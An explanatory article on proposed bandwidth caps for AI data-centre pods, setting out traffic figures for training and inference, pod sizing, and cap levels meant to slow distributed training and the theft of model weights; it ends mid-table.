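# Bandwidth limits on AI data centres: blocking distributed training and slowing the theft of model weights

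## Data-centre networks, training and model weights

Bandwidth limits on AI data centres cap how much data per second may pass between groups of AI chips, between data centres, or from a data centre to the outside world. Researchers have proposed them to block the training of large AI models and to slow the theft of finished ones. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while people who use a finished model over a network send and receive little more than text, so a well-chosen cap could block training but still allow use. The file that holds a finished model is very large, so a cap on outgoing data would make it slow to steal. At least one AI company already limits outgoing data for this purpose.

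A data centre houses computers in bulk, with the power, cooling and connections they need. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) describe the server as the smallest working unit, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Several servers sit in a rack, where a network switch connects them to each other and to the rest of the network. Racks with fast links between them form a compute cluster, and one data centre may hold several clusters. AI clusters differ from others in their chips, which are mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and in the speed of the links between those chips. A 20-megawatt data centre, the typical new build when Pilz and Heim wrote, could house about 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

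### Bits, bytes and transfer time

Network engineers usually measure data in bits (ones and zeros), while file sizes are given in bytes of eight bits each. A link of 8 gigabits per second (8 Gb/s) therefore carries 1 gigabyte per second (1 GB/s), with a lowercase b for bits and a capital B for bytes. Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before: kilo (thousand), mega (million), giga (billion), tera (trillion) and peta (thousand trillion).

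Nearly every calculation about bandwidth limits uses one formula:

transfer time = size ÷ rate

A 5-gigabyte film is 40 gigabits, or 40,000 megabits, so a home connection of 100 megabits per second would download it in 400 seconds, a little under seven minutes. Real transfers take somewhat longer because part of the traffic is addressing and error checking.

### The layers of the network

The fastest links join chips inside a single rack, in what engineers call the scale-up network. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, puts 72 of them in one rack of its current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Its product page lists 3 TB/s per chip for traffic within the rack. Older pages list a higher figure, such as the 3.6 TB/s NVIDIA promised in a technical post of January 2026. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that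 the company had edited the specification. Blackwell, the previous generation, reaches 1.8 TB/s. All these figures add the two directions together, so a Rubin chip can send 1.5 TB/s while it receives another 1.5 TB/s.

Links between racks form the scale-out network, which is slower than the links inside a rack. NVIDIA's product page lists 0.45 TB/s for each Rubin chip's connection beyond its rack, again with both directions added, which is less than a sixth of the speed inside. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the network card that serves each chip at 1.6 Tb/s, or 200 GB/s. Sites with Blackwell chips run at about half that speed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data centre design with 800 Gb/s between chips in different racks and room for hundreds of thousands of chips on one network. Speed between racks also depends on the wiring, and Microsoft's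 *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes a layout in which every chip can reach every other at the full 800 Gb/s without congestion. Traffic between machines inside a data centre, whether within a rack or between racks, is called east-west traffic.

Companies have begun to build links between sites specifically for AI, because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft laid over 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year and runs a dedicated network between its AI sites. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of data-centre regions, using equipment whose individual ports carry 800 Gb/s. The lower figure is equivalent to 20,000 such ports. Tens of thousands of chips share this capacity, so it isn't directly comparable to that of a single link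 inside a building. Meta also accepts a bottleneck between its buildings and the inter-site layer, because the networks inside the buildings can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as their connection to that layer can carry.

The last layer connects the data centre to the internet. Network engineers call this external traffic north-south. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on checking compliance with AI agreements, treats the north-south link as the natural chokepoint for an inspector. According to Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025), the company carries this traffic on a separate long-distance network that runs from its data centres to the points where it connects with outside carriers. These links have no typical speed, because a site may use one fibre or a great many, so writers on bandwidth limits use ordinary connections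 as a benchmark. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses 100 MB/s for "internet speeds". (Its figure for the cables between racks, about 400 GB/s, appears to be a mistake for 400 Gb/s.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives at least 1 Gb/s for a standard Ethernet cable and 500 Mb/s for a 5G phone.

### Weights, tokens and gradients

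A large language model is a long series of calculations using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights and fairly standard software has the model. Scher and Thiergart base their calculations on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the file is about 810 GB (Scher and Thiergart give 812 GB). Today's frontier models are several times larger. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses an estimate of 6 trillion weights for a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, which would take up 12 TB at the same precision. Operators can store weights with fewer bits each, which shrinks the file proportionally.

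The formula shows how much the layer matters for a file of this kind.

| Speed of the link | Rate in one direction | Time to move 810 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin chip, inside its rack | 1.5 TB/s | about half a second |
| One Rubin chip, between racks | 200 GB/s | 4 seconds |
| One Blackwell chip, between racks | 100 GB/s | 8 seconds |
| "Internet speed" | 100 MB/s | 2¼ hours |
| 5G phone | 62.5 MB/s | 3.6 hours |

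Text is tiny by comparison. A model takes in and produces text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one (2^17 = 131,072). A 400-word page is about 530 tokens, or a little over one kilobyte, and compression would reduce that further.

Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. The model first processes the whole prompt, then computes one new token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights stay fixed throughout. The chips together need enough memory to hold the weights, but not much more. According to Scher and Thiergart, about ten chips were enough for some of the best models in 2024, though larger groups work more efficiently. Memory per chip has grown since. A Rubin chip has 288 GB, so three could hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per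 weight, and a full rack has 20.7 TB, enough for the 12 TB in Lucid Computing's example. Even a very large model can therefore run inside one rack, on the fastest links, with only prompts and answers entering or leaving.

Training sets the weights. At each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. Together these corrections are called the gradient. The gradient contains one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is another 810 GB, produced anew at every step, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that each step took about 6.2 seconds. A single rack would take too long to complete a large training run, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. The chips must then exchange results across the slower layers of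 the network, and a bandwidth cap would obstruct this exchange.

### Two ways of splitting a training run

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. For most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, each group had 128 H100 chips and processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step. The copies must stay identical, so the groups average their gradients at the end of each step. In the simplest arrangement, every group sends its full gradient to a central server, which computes the average and sends it back for each group to apply to its own copy. Each group then sends about 810 GB per step and receives the same amount. In practice, developers prefer schemes in which the groups pass partial sums among themselves. These move more data in total but avoid overloading one machine.

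A slow link delays training because the groups cannot correctly start the next step until the average arrives. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a step takes about 6 seconds to compute and the exchange takes 60, so the run lasts roughly ten times as long as it would with a near-instant exchange, and the chips are idle for most of it. Developers can reduce the delay by computing and communicating at the same time, but this helps little once the exchange takes far longer than the computation.

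Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the text. A language model consists of layers, each of which takes the output of the one before. One group of chips might hold the first two layers, a second group the next two, and so on. Each group sends the next an intermediate result for each token, known as the token's activations. In Llama 3.1 405B this is a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. Each group also sends corrections of the same size back to the group before it. The groups use these to compute the gradients for their own layers, so none has to send a gradient for the whole model.

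Which training method suits a slow network depends on whether the problem is low bandwidth or high latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before the first bit arrives, which grows with distance. Data parallelism copes well with high latency because it communicates only at the end of each step. Scher and Thiergart, citing work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, note that pipeline parallelism has an advantage where bandwidth is scarce. The two methods can also be used together. A bandwidth cap based only on the exchange of full gradients may therefore be too loose, and Scher and Thiergart say that a thorough version of their own example limit would have to account for other forms of parallelism.

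### The two purposes of a limit

The first purpose is to show a treaty partner or regulator that no large training run is under way. Scher and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement to hold training below some threshold. Inspecting the software would expose the algorithms, data and weights that both sides most want to keep secret. The physical wiring is much less sensitive. If inspections and camera footage show that the chips sit in small groups with only low-bandwidth connections between the groups, they also show that a large training run there would be extremely slow, whatever the software is doing. This evidence covers only the chips that the verifier knows about, so the scheme also needs a reliable record of how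 many chips there are and where.

Two of the proposals that began the discussion in 2024 had this aim. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, discussed building chips that work at full speed only within a "fixed set" of other chips. Scher and Thiergart instead proposed restricting the network equipment around the chips, so that the limit could apply to chips already in use. They called each group of chips with fast internal links and a capped external link a pod. They aimed to make large training runs take around 100 times as long as on the same chips without the cap, but did not expect to make such runs impossible. Work on the idea has since gone beyond calculations to experiments on real AI chips, reported in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

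The second purpose is to stop exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights out of a secured place. The third of the 2024 proposals, Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, was published by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt suggested limiting the total data that leaves the servers where a model runs, so that even an attacker in full control of those servers could not get the weights out over the network, while customers still received their answers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the same concern at the scale of whole buildings, with a design that protects models against the most capable states, partly through devices that let data pass in one direction only.

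The two kinds of limit differ in where they apply and how strict they must be. A cap meant to block distributed training applies around each pod and must restrict traffic between pods in the same building. An egress limit, which caps outgoing data, more naturally applies around the whole data centre and need not restrict incoming traffic. Scher and Thiergart use a ten-hour transfer to show the difference in strictness. If groups of chips need ten hours to exchange one set of gradients, that may deter a developer from distributed training, which requires a great many such exchanges. But a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a limit that let a copy out in ten hours would not prevent the theft.

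## How much data training and remote use send

Scher and Thiergart estimated how much more data a pod sends and receives when it trains Llama 3.1 405B than when it runs the finished model. They tried to err on the side of underestimating the difference, using a low figure for training traffic and a high one for inference.

### Gradients and text in Llama 3.1 405B

The calculation depends on the length of a training step, which can be worked out from Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For most of the run, 16,384 H100 chips processed about 16.8 million tokens per step, and each chip sustained 400 trillion operations per second. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. With 405 billion weights, a step therefore took 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or 4.1 × 10^19, operations. At the chips' combined speed of 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, that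 took 6.2 seconds.

Scher and Thiergart treat each of the run's 128 groups of 128 chips as a pod, which exchanges a full gradient at every step:

812 GB ÷ 6.2 s = 131 GB/s in each direction

This is about 1 GB/s per chip, or 2 per cent of the 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) that Meta's network provided for each chip. The real run sent more, because Meta exchanged gradients at 32 bits per number rather than the 16 that Scher and Thiergart assume.

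For inference they use speeds from the same paper, in which 16 chips read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. A pod of 128 would read 40,000:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s

Sending answers takes less bandwidth than receiving prompts. The 16 chips generated only about 1,000 tokens per second, equivalent to 17 KB/s from a full pod. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure of 85 KB/s, which assumes the pod does almost nothing but read prompts. As a check, they also calculate that the pod read 45 KB/s of text during training. Dividing 131 GB/s by 85 KB/s gives a ratio of about 1.5 million.

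The inference speed is the least reliable number here. Scher and Thiergart scale it up from 16 chips to 128, although each chip may process more in a larger group. They call this a major source of error, since companies publish little about large inference clusters. Techniques such as storing weights with fewer bits would raise the speed further. Some of their simplifications instead overstate the data sent, because real pods spend much of their time generating text, which is slower than reading it, and operators could compress tokens well below 17 bits.

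The ratio also applies only to text, and only to training in which pods exchange full gradients after every step. A gradient is the same size no matter how much text the pod processed to compute it, so a pod that processes more text between exchanges sends less data per token.

### Faster inference since 2024

Inference has turned out to be much faster than the 2024 figure implied. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, reported that eight H100s read 52,300 tokens per second with DeepSeek's model. That is about 6,500 per chip, 21 times the speed used to calculate the 85 KB/s, on the same type of chip. At this rate, a pod of 128 chips would take in 1.8 MB/s. Much of the difference comes from the model's design. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its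 weights for each token (37 billion out of 671 billion, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025)), while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them.

MIRI made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in July 2026. The gradient takes up 1.342 TB at 16 bits per number. If a step lasts ten seconds, a group of chips sends 134 GB/s and receives the same amount, which MIRI rounds to the order of 100 GB/s. For inference, MIRI assumes 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, for a total of 1.4 MB/s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* lists a much lower peak of 2,965 tokens per second for the H200, an upgraded H100.

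Lucid Computing starts instead from the computing power of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. At half its peak speed, the rack could read 450,000 tokens per second with a model that has 6 trillion weights and uses 400 billion of them per token. At four bytes per token, the average for ordinary text, this would require 1.8 MB/s. Lucid triples this to 5–6 MB/s to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions. For training a model ten times larger across 36 racks, Lucid estimates that each rack would have to send about 3.3 TB of gradients every 9.3 seconds. All these figures come from a model of the rack rather than from measurements, in an appendix that Lucid generated with Anthropic's Claude.

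| Model and group of chips | Tokens read per chip per second | Bytes per token | Incoming text | Gradients, one direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 128 H100s | 313 | 2.1 | 85 KB/s | 131 GB/s | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, 72 chips | 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s | 134 GB/s | 93,000 |
| 6 trillion weights (60 trillion in training), 72 Blackwell chips | 6,250 | 12, with overhead | 5–6 MB/s | 360 GB/s | about 65,000 |

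Lucid's model needs about as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 405B, so its higher reading speed comes from faster chips and the assumption that they run at half their peak. MIRI's higher speed comes partly from DeepSeek-R1 using only a small share of its weights for each token. Overhead then roughly triples Lucid's total. Chips read several times faster than they write, so workloads with long prompts and short answers bring in the most data. Lucid also assumes that applications resend the whole conversation with every request. The ratio has fallen below 100,000 mainly because inference traffic has grown with reading speed, while all three calculations use training steps of six to ten seconds.

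Even a large AI service takes in little text. According to DeepSeek's own statistics, reported in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, its V3 and R1 models received 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion over 24 hours in February 2025, counting all users of the website, the app and the programming interface. At 17 bits per token, this averages 15 MB/s in and 4 MB/s out. One pod in the Llama training run would send nearly 9,000 times as much data as this whole service received.

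### Pipeline parallelism and other ways of splitting a model

The gap is much narrower in pipeline parallelism, which sends a list of activations for each token. Counting the corrections that come back, the difference from plain text, token for token, is:

16,384 numbers × 16 bits × 2 ÷ 17 bits ≈ 31,000

Scher and Thiergart conclude more cautiously that pipeline parallelism needs at least 1,000 times as much communication as inference. This lower figure allows for compression and for models with shorter activation lists, such as the 5,000 numbers in one of their examples. They also point out that a model with ten times as many weights has a gradient ten times as large, but its activation lists are only modestly longer. On a slow network, pipeline parallelism therefore becomes more attractive relative to data parallelism as models grow.

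Traffic per second also depends on how much of the model each group holds. If the 128 groups in Meta's run had each held one 128th of Llama 3.1 405B, all 2.7 million tokens per second would have passed through every group. At 33 KB per token, each boundary between groups would have carried 88 GB/s in each direction, about two-thirds of the gradient traffic. Splitting the model this way saves more when the model is so large that each group does a lot of calculation per token. Lucid's assumptions for a model with 60 trillion weights imply about 27 GB/s per rack, some 5,000 times its estimate for text.

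Two other methods need much more bandwidth because they send activations within every layer, or nearly every layer. Tensor parallelism splits individual tables of weights within a layer across chips, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. Meta kept this traffic inside single servers, on the fastest links. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model (separate blocks of weights) on different chips. It sends each token's activations to the experts that token needs, which in DeepSeek's case is eight out of 256. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a speed of over 40 GB/s for this exchange between machines.

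Large training runs combine several methods of parallelism. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on 2,048 chips with 16-way pipeline parallelism, 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers, and data parallelism. A cap slows only the traffic that crosses a pod's boundary, so the relevant comparison is between inference and whichever method sends the least data across that boundary.

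### Prompts, answers and updates

Besides prompts, commands and answers, remote use also requires sending software updates and new models to the chips. Loading a model transfers all its weights, and in MIRI's small trial on four chips this briefly exceeded the limit that later inference traffic stayed under. Such transfers are rare and one-way, unlike the constant two-way exchange in training.

The formatting and metadata around an answer can take up far more space than its text. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) reports measurements of AI services made for 3GPP, which sets mobile network standards. Requests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per token, close to Lucid's figure of four. Answers that arrived piece by piece took 398 to 440 bytes per token, because each piece carried its own formatting and metadata. Lucid's rack can generate about 100,000 tokens per second. At 400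 bytes each, those tokens would need 40 MB/s, whereas Lucid estimates 1–2 MB/s for outgoing text.

An operator could avoid most of this by sending only tokens out of the pod and adding the formatting on a server outside the capped link. DeepSeek's system already has a separate server that receives requests and passes them to the machines running the model, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

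### Images and video

Images and video use more bytes than text for the same amount of computation. Lucid puts image input at 50 to 150 bytes per token, and estimates that a rack with a heavy load of images would take in 30–60 MB/s. Gradient traffic would still be thousands of times greater, but pipeline parallelism at 27 GB/s would send only about 450 to 900 times as much as the image input. In tests that Bouazizi reports, a request to analyse a video uploaded about 1.3 MB, as much as a text prompt of roughly 300,000 tokens.

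Generated images need much more outgoing bandwidth than text. MIRI ran an image model that received one request every two seconds, and traffic between machines peaked at about 700 KB/s, compared with about 10 KB/s for text. Video caused less traffic than images because the chips took so long to compute each five-second clip. Faster chips would shorten that time, so this result may not hold for larger systems.

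Scher and Thiergart did not settle on a solution. They suggested limiting most pods to text and watching the others more closely, or letting pods receive images and video but produce only text. They also considered compressing the material on one side of the link and restoring it on the other, but thought this could be difficult. One of Bouazizi's test set-ups does something similar for incoming video. The user's device converts video frames into tokens and sends only the tokens' ID numbers, at about 2.5 bytes per token including network overhead.

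### Agents that resend their history

Agents are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each call to the model typically includes the instructions, the whole conversation and all earlier tool results. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that the total input therefore grows with the square of the number of steps.

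In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, the median step involved about 119,000 tokens of history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. Resending the history makes the request 137 times as long as the new material alone, or about 480 KB at four bytes per token. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports average inputs 54 to 560 times as long as the outputs, although the new part of the input was only 1.5 to 7.3 times as long. The history also grows during a task. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that in software sessions it rose from 70,000 tokens per step in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last.

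The chips seldom have to process all of this again, because they keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. In TraceLab, 95.7 per cent of input tokens came from this cache. But the cache doesn't necessarily reduce the data sent, because the user's software may still send the full text every time, as Bouazizi notes.

This weakens Lucid's estimate, which assumes that a rack can take in text only as fast as it can process it. With 95.7 per cent of tokens already in the cache, the same rack could accept about 23 times as many tokens, or 42 MB/s before overhead. Lucid's design avoids this by sending every request to a random pod, which is unlikely to hold the right cache. That keeps incoming traffic low, but the chips must process the full history at every step, at considerable cost to the operator. Keeping the history inside the data centre and sending only the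 new part would reduce the traffic directly.

Tool calls also add traffic. In the 3GPP measurements, a personal assistant agent sent about 176 KB and received 354 KB per turn, in exchanges with both the model and outside services. The share of this traffic that crosses the capped link depends on where the tools run. Lucid would require tools to run outside the pod, so that the model sends out a short instruction and receives the result in its next prompt.

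### Inference split across machines

Some inference sends nearly as much data between machines as training does. According to the CloudMatrix384 paper, DeepSeek's models process prompts on units of 32 chips in four servers, and the experts on those chips exchange activations for every token. A bandwidth cap between individual servers would make this unworkable, so the fast links inside a pod have to connect all four servers.

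Many operators use separate machines for reading prompts and generating answers, because reading depends mostly on calculating speed and generating on memory speed. The KV cache must then move from the first set of machines to the second. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this is typically the largest flow between machines in such systems. *NetKV* (2026) gives a cache size of 320 KB per token for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 150,000 times the size of the token. For one long request in *Lynx* (2026), the cache came to 23.5 GB and took about two seconds to cross a 100 Gb/s link.

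*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that eight H200s running the model MiniMax-M2.5 generated about 60 Gb/s of KV cache with prompts of 32,000 tokens. At that rate, 128 chips would send 120 GB/s, almost as much as the 131 GB/s of gradients that a pod of the same size sends in Scher and Thiergart's example. A cap that allowed this kind of inference between pods would do little to stop training.

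Newer models send less data because only some of their layers keep a full record of earlier tokens. One such model, MiMo-V2-Flash, produced about a thirteenth as much data as MiniMax-M2.5 in the same test. Moonshot and Tsinghua calculated that 32 H200s reading long prompts for such a model would send an average of 13 Gb/s, or 1.6 GB/s, to a second cluster that writes the answers. That rate is modest for a link between data centres, but it is about 300 times Lucid's text estimate for a rack with more than twice as many chips. Under a cap sized for text, an operator would have to run both stages in the same pod.

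## Choosing the size of a pod and the level of the cap

The designer of a bandwidth limit has to choose how many chips share a pod and how much data may cross the pod's boundary per second (the cap). The pod must be large enough to run a big model efficiently, but too small to train one by itself in a reasonable time. The cap must be above what inference needs, but far enough below what training needs to make training across many pods impractical. A larger or faster pod handles more text, so it needs a higher cap.

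### How many chips to put in a pod

A pod needs at least enough memory to hold the model. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total. Scher and Thiergart chose a much larger pod of 128 H100s. They expected inference to keep getting more efficient up to roughly that size, and Meta had used groups of 128 chips for most of Llama's training.

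The maximum pod size depends on how much training a pod could do alone, since the cap doesn't limit traffic inside it. Meta's run used 128 groups of this size at once. A single pod would need about 128 times as long to do the same run, which is close to the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want for runs across many pods. A pod of 1,024 H100s would need only 16 times as long.

The number of chips is a poor measure in the long term, because each generation is faster. Lucid Computing assumes that its pod of 72 Blackwell chips trains at 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second. The 128 H100s in each of Meta's groups trained at 5.1 × 10^16. The newer pod has little more than half as many chips but over five times the speed, partly because Lucid assumes less precise arithmetic. An agreement that fixed the number of chips would allow more training inside each pod with every upgrade.

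Lucid instead sizes its pod by memory, making it the smallest arrangement that can serve a model of an agreed maximum size with reasonable efficiency. A model with 6 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of chip memory, leaving the rest for the KV cache and other intermediate results. Training needs much more memory, which Lucid puts at 8 to 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also store the gradient and a record of recent corrections. Training a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights, would need 480 to 960 TB, or the chip memory of 36 to 71 pods. Since no pod could hold a complete copy, traffic that normally stays on the fastest links would have to cross the capped ones.

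This protection is weaker for smaller models. By the same arithmetic, training a model only twice the agreed size would need the memory of 7 to 14 pods. The protection also depends on how much other storage each pod has, so Lucid recommends that operators declare all local storage and that inspectors check it.

Very small pods could restrict inference as well as training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator of a data centre with four-chip pods could show that it was not running the largest models efficiently. Their example is out of date, because four Rubin chips have enough memory to hold Llama 3.1 405B.

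Commercial operators are moving towards larger groups of chips. A draft submitted in February 2026 to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes inference systems with "hundreds or thousands" of chips, in which some machines read prompts and others write answers. An operator could divide such a system into pods if each pod contained both kinds of machine, but could then less freely move chips between the two tasks as demand changed. Scher and Thiergart expected operators who wanted faster inference to use smaller pods, so that the traffic would still fit under the cap.

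### How Scher and Thiergart arrive at 1 Mb/s

In the 2024 example, ordinary training sends 131 GB/s out of each pod, while text inference takes in 85 KB/s. Many caps between these figures would stop ordinary training, but developers can also train in ways that send less. Scher and Thiergart allow for a run in which pods exchange results 100 times less often and compress each exchange to a hundredth of its size. They also assume that the chips keep computing during the exchange. Each pod then sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, instead of 812 GB every 6.2 seconds:

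8.12 GB ÷ 620 s = 13.1 MB/s in each direction

They want to give this run a slowdown factor of about 100, meaning that it would take about 100 times as long as on the same chips without the cap. The cap must therefore be about a hundredth of what the run needs:

13.1 MB/s ÷ 100 = 131 KB/s

Scher and Thiergart recommend 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction. At this speed, an exchange of 8.12 GB takes 18 hours. The chips have only about ten minutes of work to do in that time, so training slows by a factor of 105. If the pods exchanged full gradients after every step, each exchange would take 75 days.

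A hundredfold slowdown would stretch a three-month run to 25 years. For some training methods, an operator could shorten this by using many more chips. Lucid estimates the cost for a run of 10^27 operations, which 440 pods could complete in three months without a cap. With a slowdown factor of about 370, even 10,000 pods (720,000 chips) would need about four years. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the computing time would cost $50–100 billion.

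The 1 Mb/s cap cannot be lowered much without slowing inference, because it is only about 1.5 times the estimated inference traffic. Even a cap equal to that traffic, 85 KB/s, would slow the 13.1 MB/s run by a factor of only 154. If developers cut the run's traffic by another factor of ten, no cap that allowed full-speed inference could slow the run by more than a factor of about 15. Scher and Thiergart call their allowance for methods of sending less data rough and "a large source of error", and offer the limit only as a demonstration. They think better training methods are unlikely to completely close the gap in data volume between gradients and text, but expect that the limit may have to change over time.

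Separate caps for incoming and outgoing traffic would slow training more while still allowing text inference. Data-parallel training sends as much data out of a pod as it brings in, whereas text inference sends out much less. Scher and Thiergart estimate 17 KB/s for answers. With the same margin of about 1.5, the outgoing cap could be 25 KB/s, which would raise the slowdown factor for the 13.1 MB/s run to more than 500. They favour separate caps based on the pod's declared use, although their worked example uses one figure for both directions.

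They also check the cap against pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers. They consider a model 128 times deeper than Llama 3.1 405B, split across 128 pods. If the pods pass on 5,000 activation values for each token, each token takes 10 KB, so a link of 125 KB/s carries 12.5 tokens per second. If compression raised that a hundredfold, the pods would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run.

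That comparison overstates the effect of the cap, because the model in the example is much larger than Meta's. If each pod's share needs as much calculation per token as the whole of Llama 3.1 405B, the same chips could process only about 21,000 tokens per second without a cap. The cap would then slow them by a factor of about 1,700 without compression, or 17 with hundredfold compression of activations. The second figure is well short of 100, so the result depends heavily on whether that much compression is realistic.

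### What 1 Mb/s would allow today

At 17 bits per token, 1 Mb/s carries about 59,000 tokens per second. That covers the 40,000 tokens per second that Scher and Thiergart assumed for 128 H100s. At the speed the SGLang team measured in 2025, 1 Mb/s would be enough for only nine chips, fewer than the 32 on which DeepSeek's models normally process prompts.

Compression could restore some of the margin. Scher and Thiergart think tokens could probably be compressed to less than one bit each. At one bit per token, a pod of 128 chips running at the faster speed would need about 105 KB/s, just under the cap. The operator would have to compress every prompt before it reached the capped link and strip out nearly all the formatting that normally accompanies it.

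Delay matters as well as average speed, because users notice it. The median step of a coding agent in *TraceLab* transfers about 480 KB if the software resends the full history as plain text. This takes almost four seconds over a 125 KB/s link, even if nobody else is using the pod. A cap this low would suit agents only if their history stayed inside the pod.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* derives a similar cap differently, from Google's total volume of 480 trillion tokens per month and an estimate that the company had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in H100 chips) in late 2025. Spread evenly over racks of 100 H100-equivalents, this volume comes to about 6,000 tokens, or 20 KB, per rack per second. (The post mistakenly gives 12 billion tokens.) The proposed cap of 100 KB/s is five times this average.

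This average is a weak basis for a limit because it covers all of Google's chips, whatever they were doing. Racks that serve popular models at busy times must take in far more than the average. Lucid starts from the most text a rack could process and gets 1.8 MB/s before overhead, about 90 times the figure derived from Google's volume. Faster chips explain only part of that difference.

### Loading a model through the cap

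Under a fixed 1 Mb/s cap, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, as long as sending a full gradient. This delay would make the chips practically unusable.

Ordinary data centres have plenty of bandwidth for this. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard NVIDIA layout in which every chip has a 400 Gb/s link for traffic with other chips. Each server of eight chips also has a storage link of up to 400 Gb/s, which brings in training data, saved models and stored KV caches. One storage link at full speed could deliver 812 GB in about 16 seconds. A bandwidth limit has to cover both networks, because operators keep them separate to stop large file transfers from disturbing the traffic between chips.

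Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch with a slow setting, such as 1 Mb/s, and a fast one, such as 400 Gb/s. The operator could use the fast setting periodically, for example every 48 hours, and inspectors or cameras could check the switch's position. They leave the details to future work. One difficulty is that a full gradient is as large as the model, so inspectors could not tell from the amount of data alone which of the two had passed through.

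MIRI ran into the same problem in its trial and suggests several remedies. A verifier could measure the total volume over a longer period instead of the speed at each moment. One transfer of 810 GB averages only 0.3 MB/s over a month. But the period has to be long. MIRI's trial used an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, and the same transfer would take almost 17 days at that rate.

Another remedy, similar to the switch, is to permit rare bursts. Since loading sends data in only one direction, a verifier could treat it differently from training.

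MIRI's most thorough suggestion is a loading server that the verifier trusts. The operator copies the weights to this server, which checks that they belong to a permitted model and then passes them to the pod at high speed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a similar arrangement for pods whose memory a verifier regularly erases. The operator reloads a declared model from an approved list through a separate fast channel, whose traffic does not count towards the cap.

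Checking the weights gives much better evidence than measuring the size of a transfer. But it also reduces the secrecy that made bandwidth limits attractive, because the operator must trust equipment that handles the complete model.

A high enough cap makes a special channel less necessary. At the 1 Gb/s that Lucid proposes, its 6 TB model would load in about 13 hours. That wait would still be inconvenient after a fault or a power cut, because the 4 TB of fast storage in Lucid's example pod is too small to hold a spare copy.

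### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

The caps proposed so far range from about 1 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s per group of chips. The last column shows how long an 810 GB model would take to load without an exception to the cap.

| Proposal | Chips inside the cap | Cap | Cap per chip | Traffic it allows for | Loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) | 8 kb/s | Text, 85 KB/s | 75 days |
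| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About 100 H100-equivalents | 0.8 Mb/s (100 KB/s) | 8 kb/s | Text, 20 KB/s on average | 94 days |
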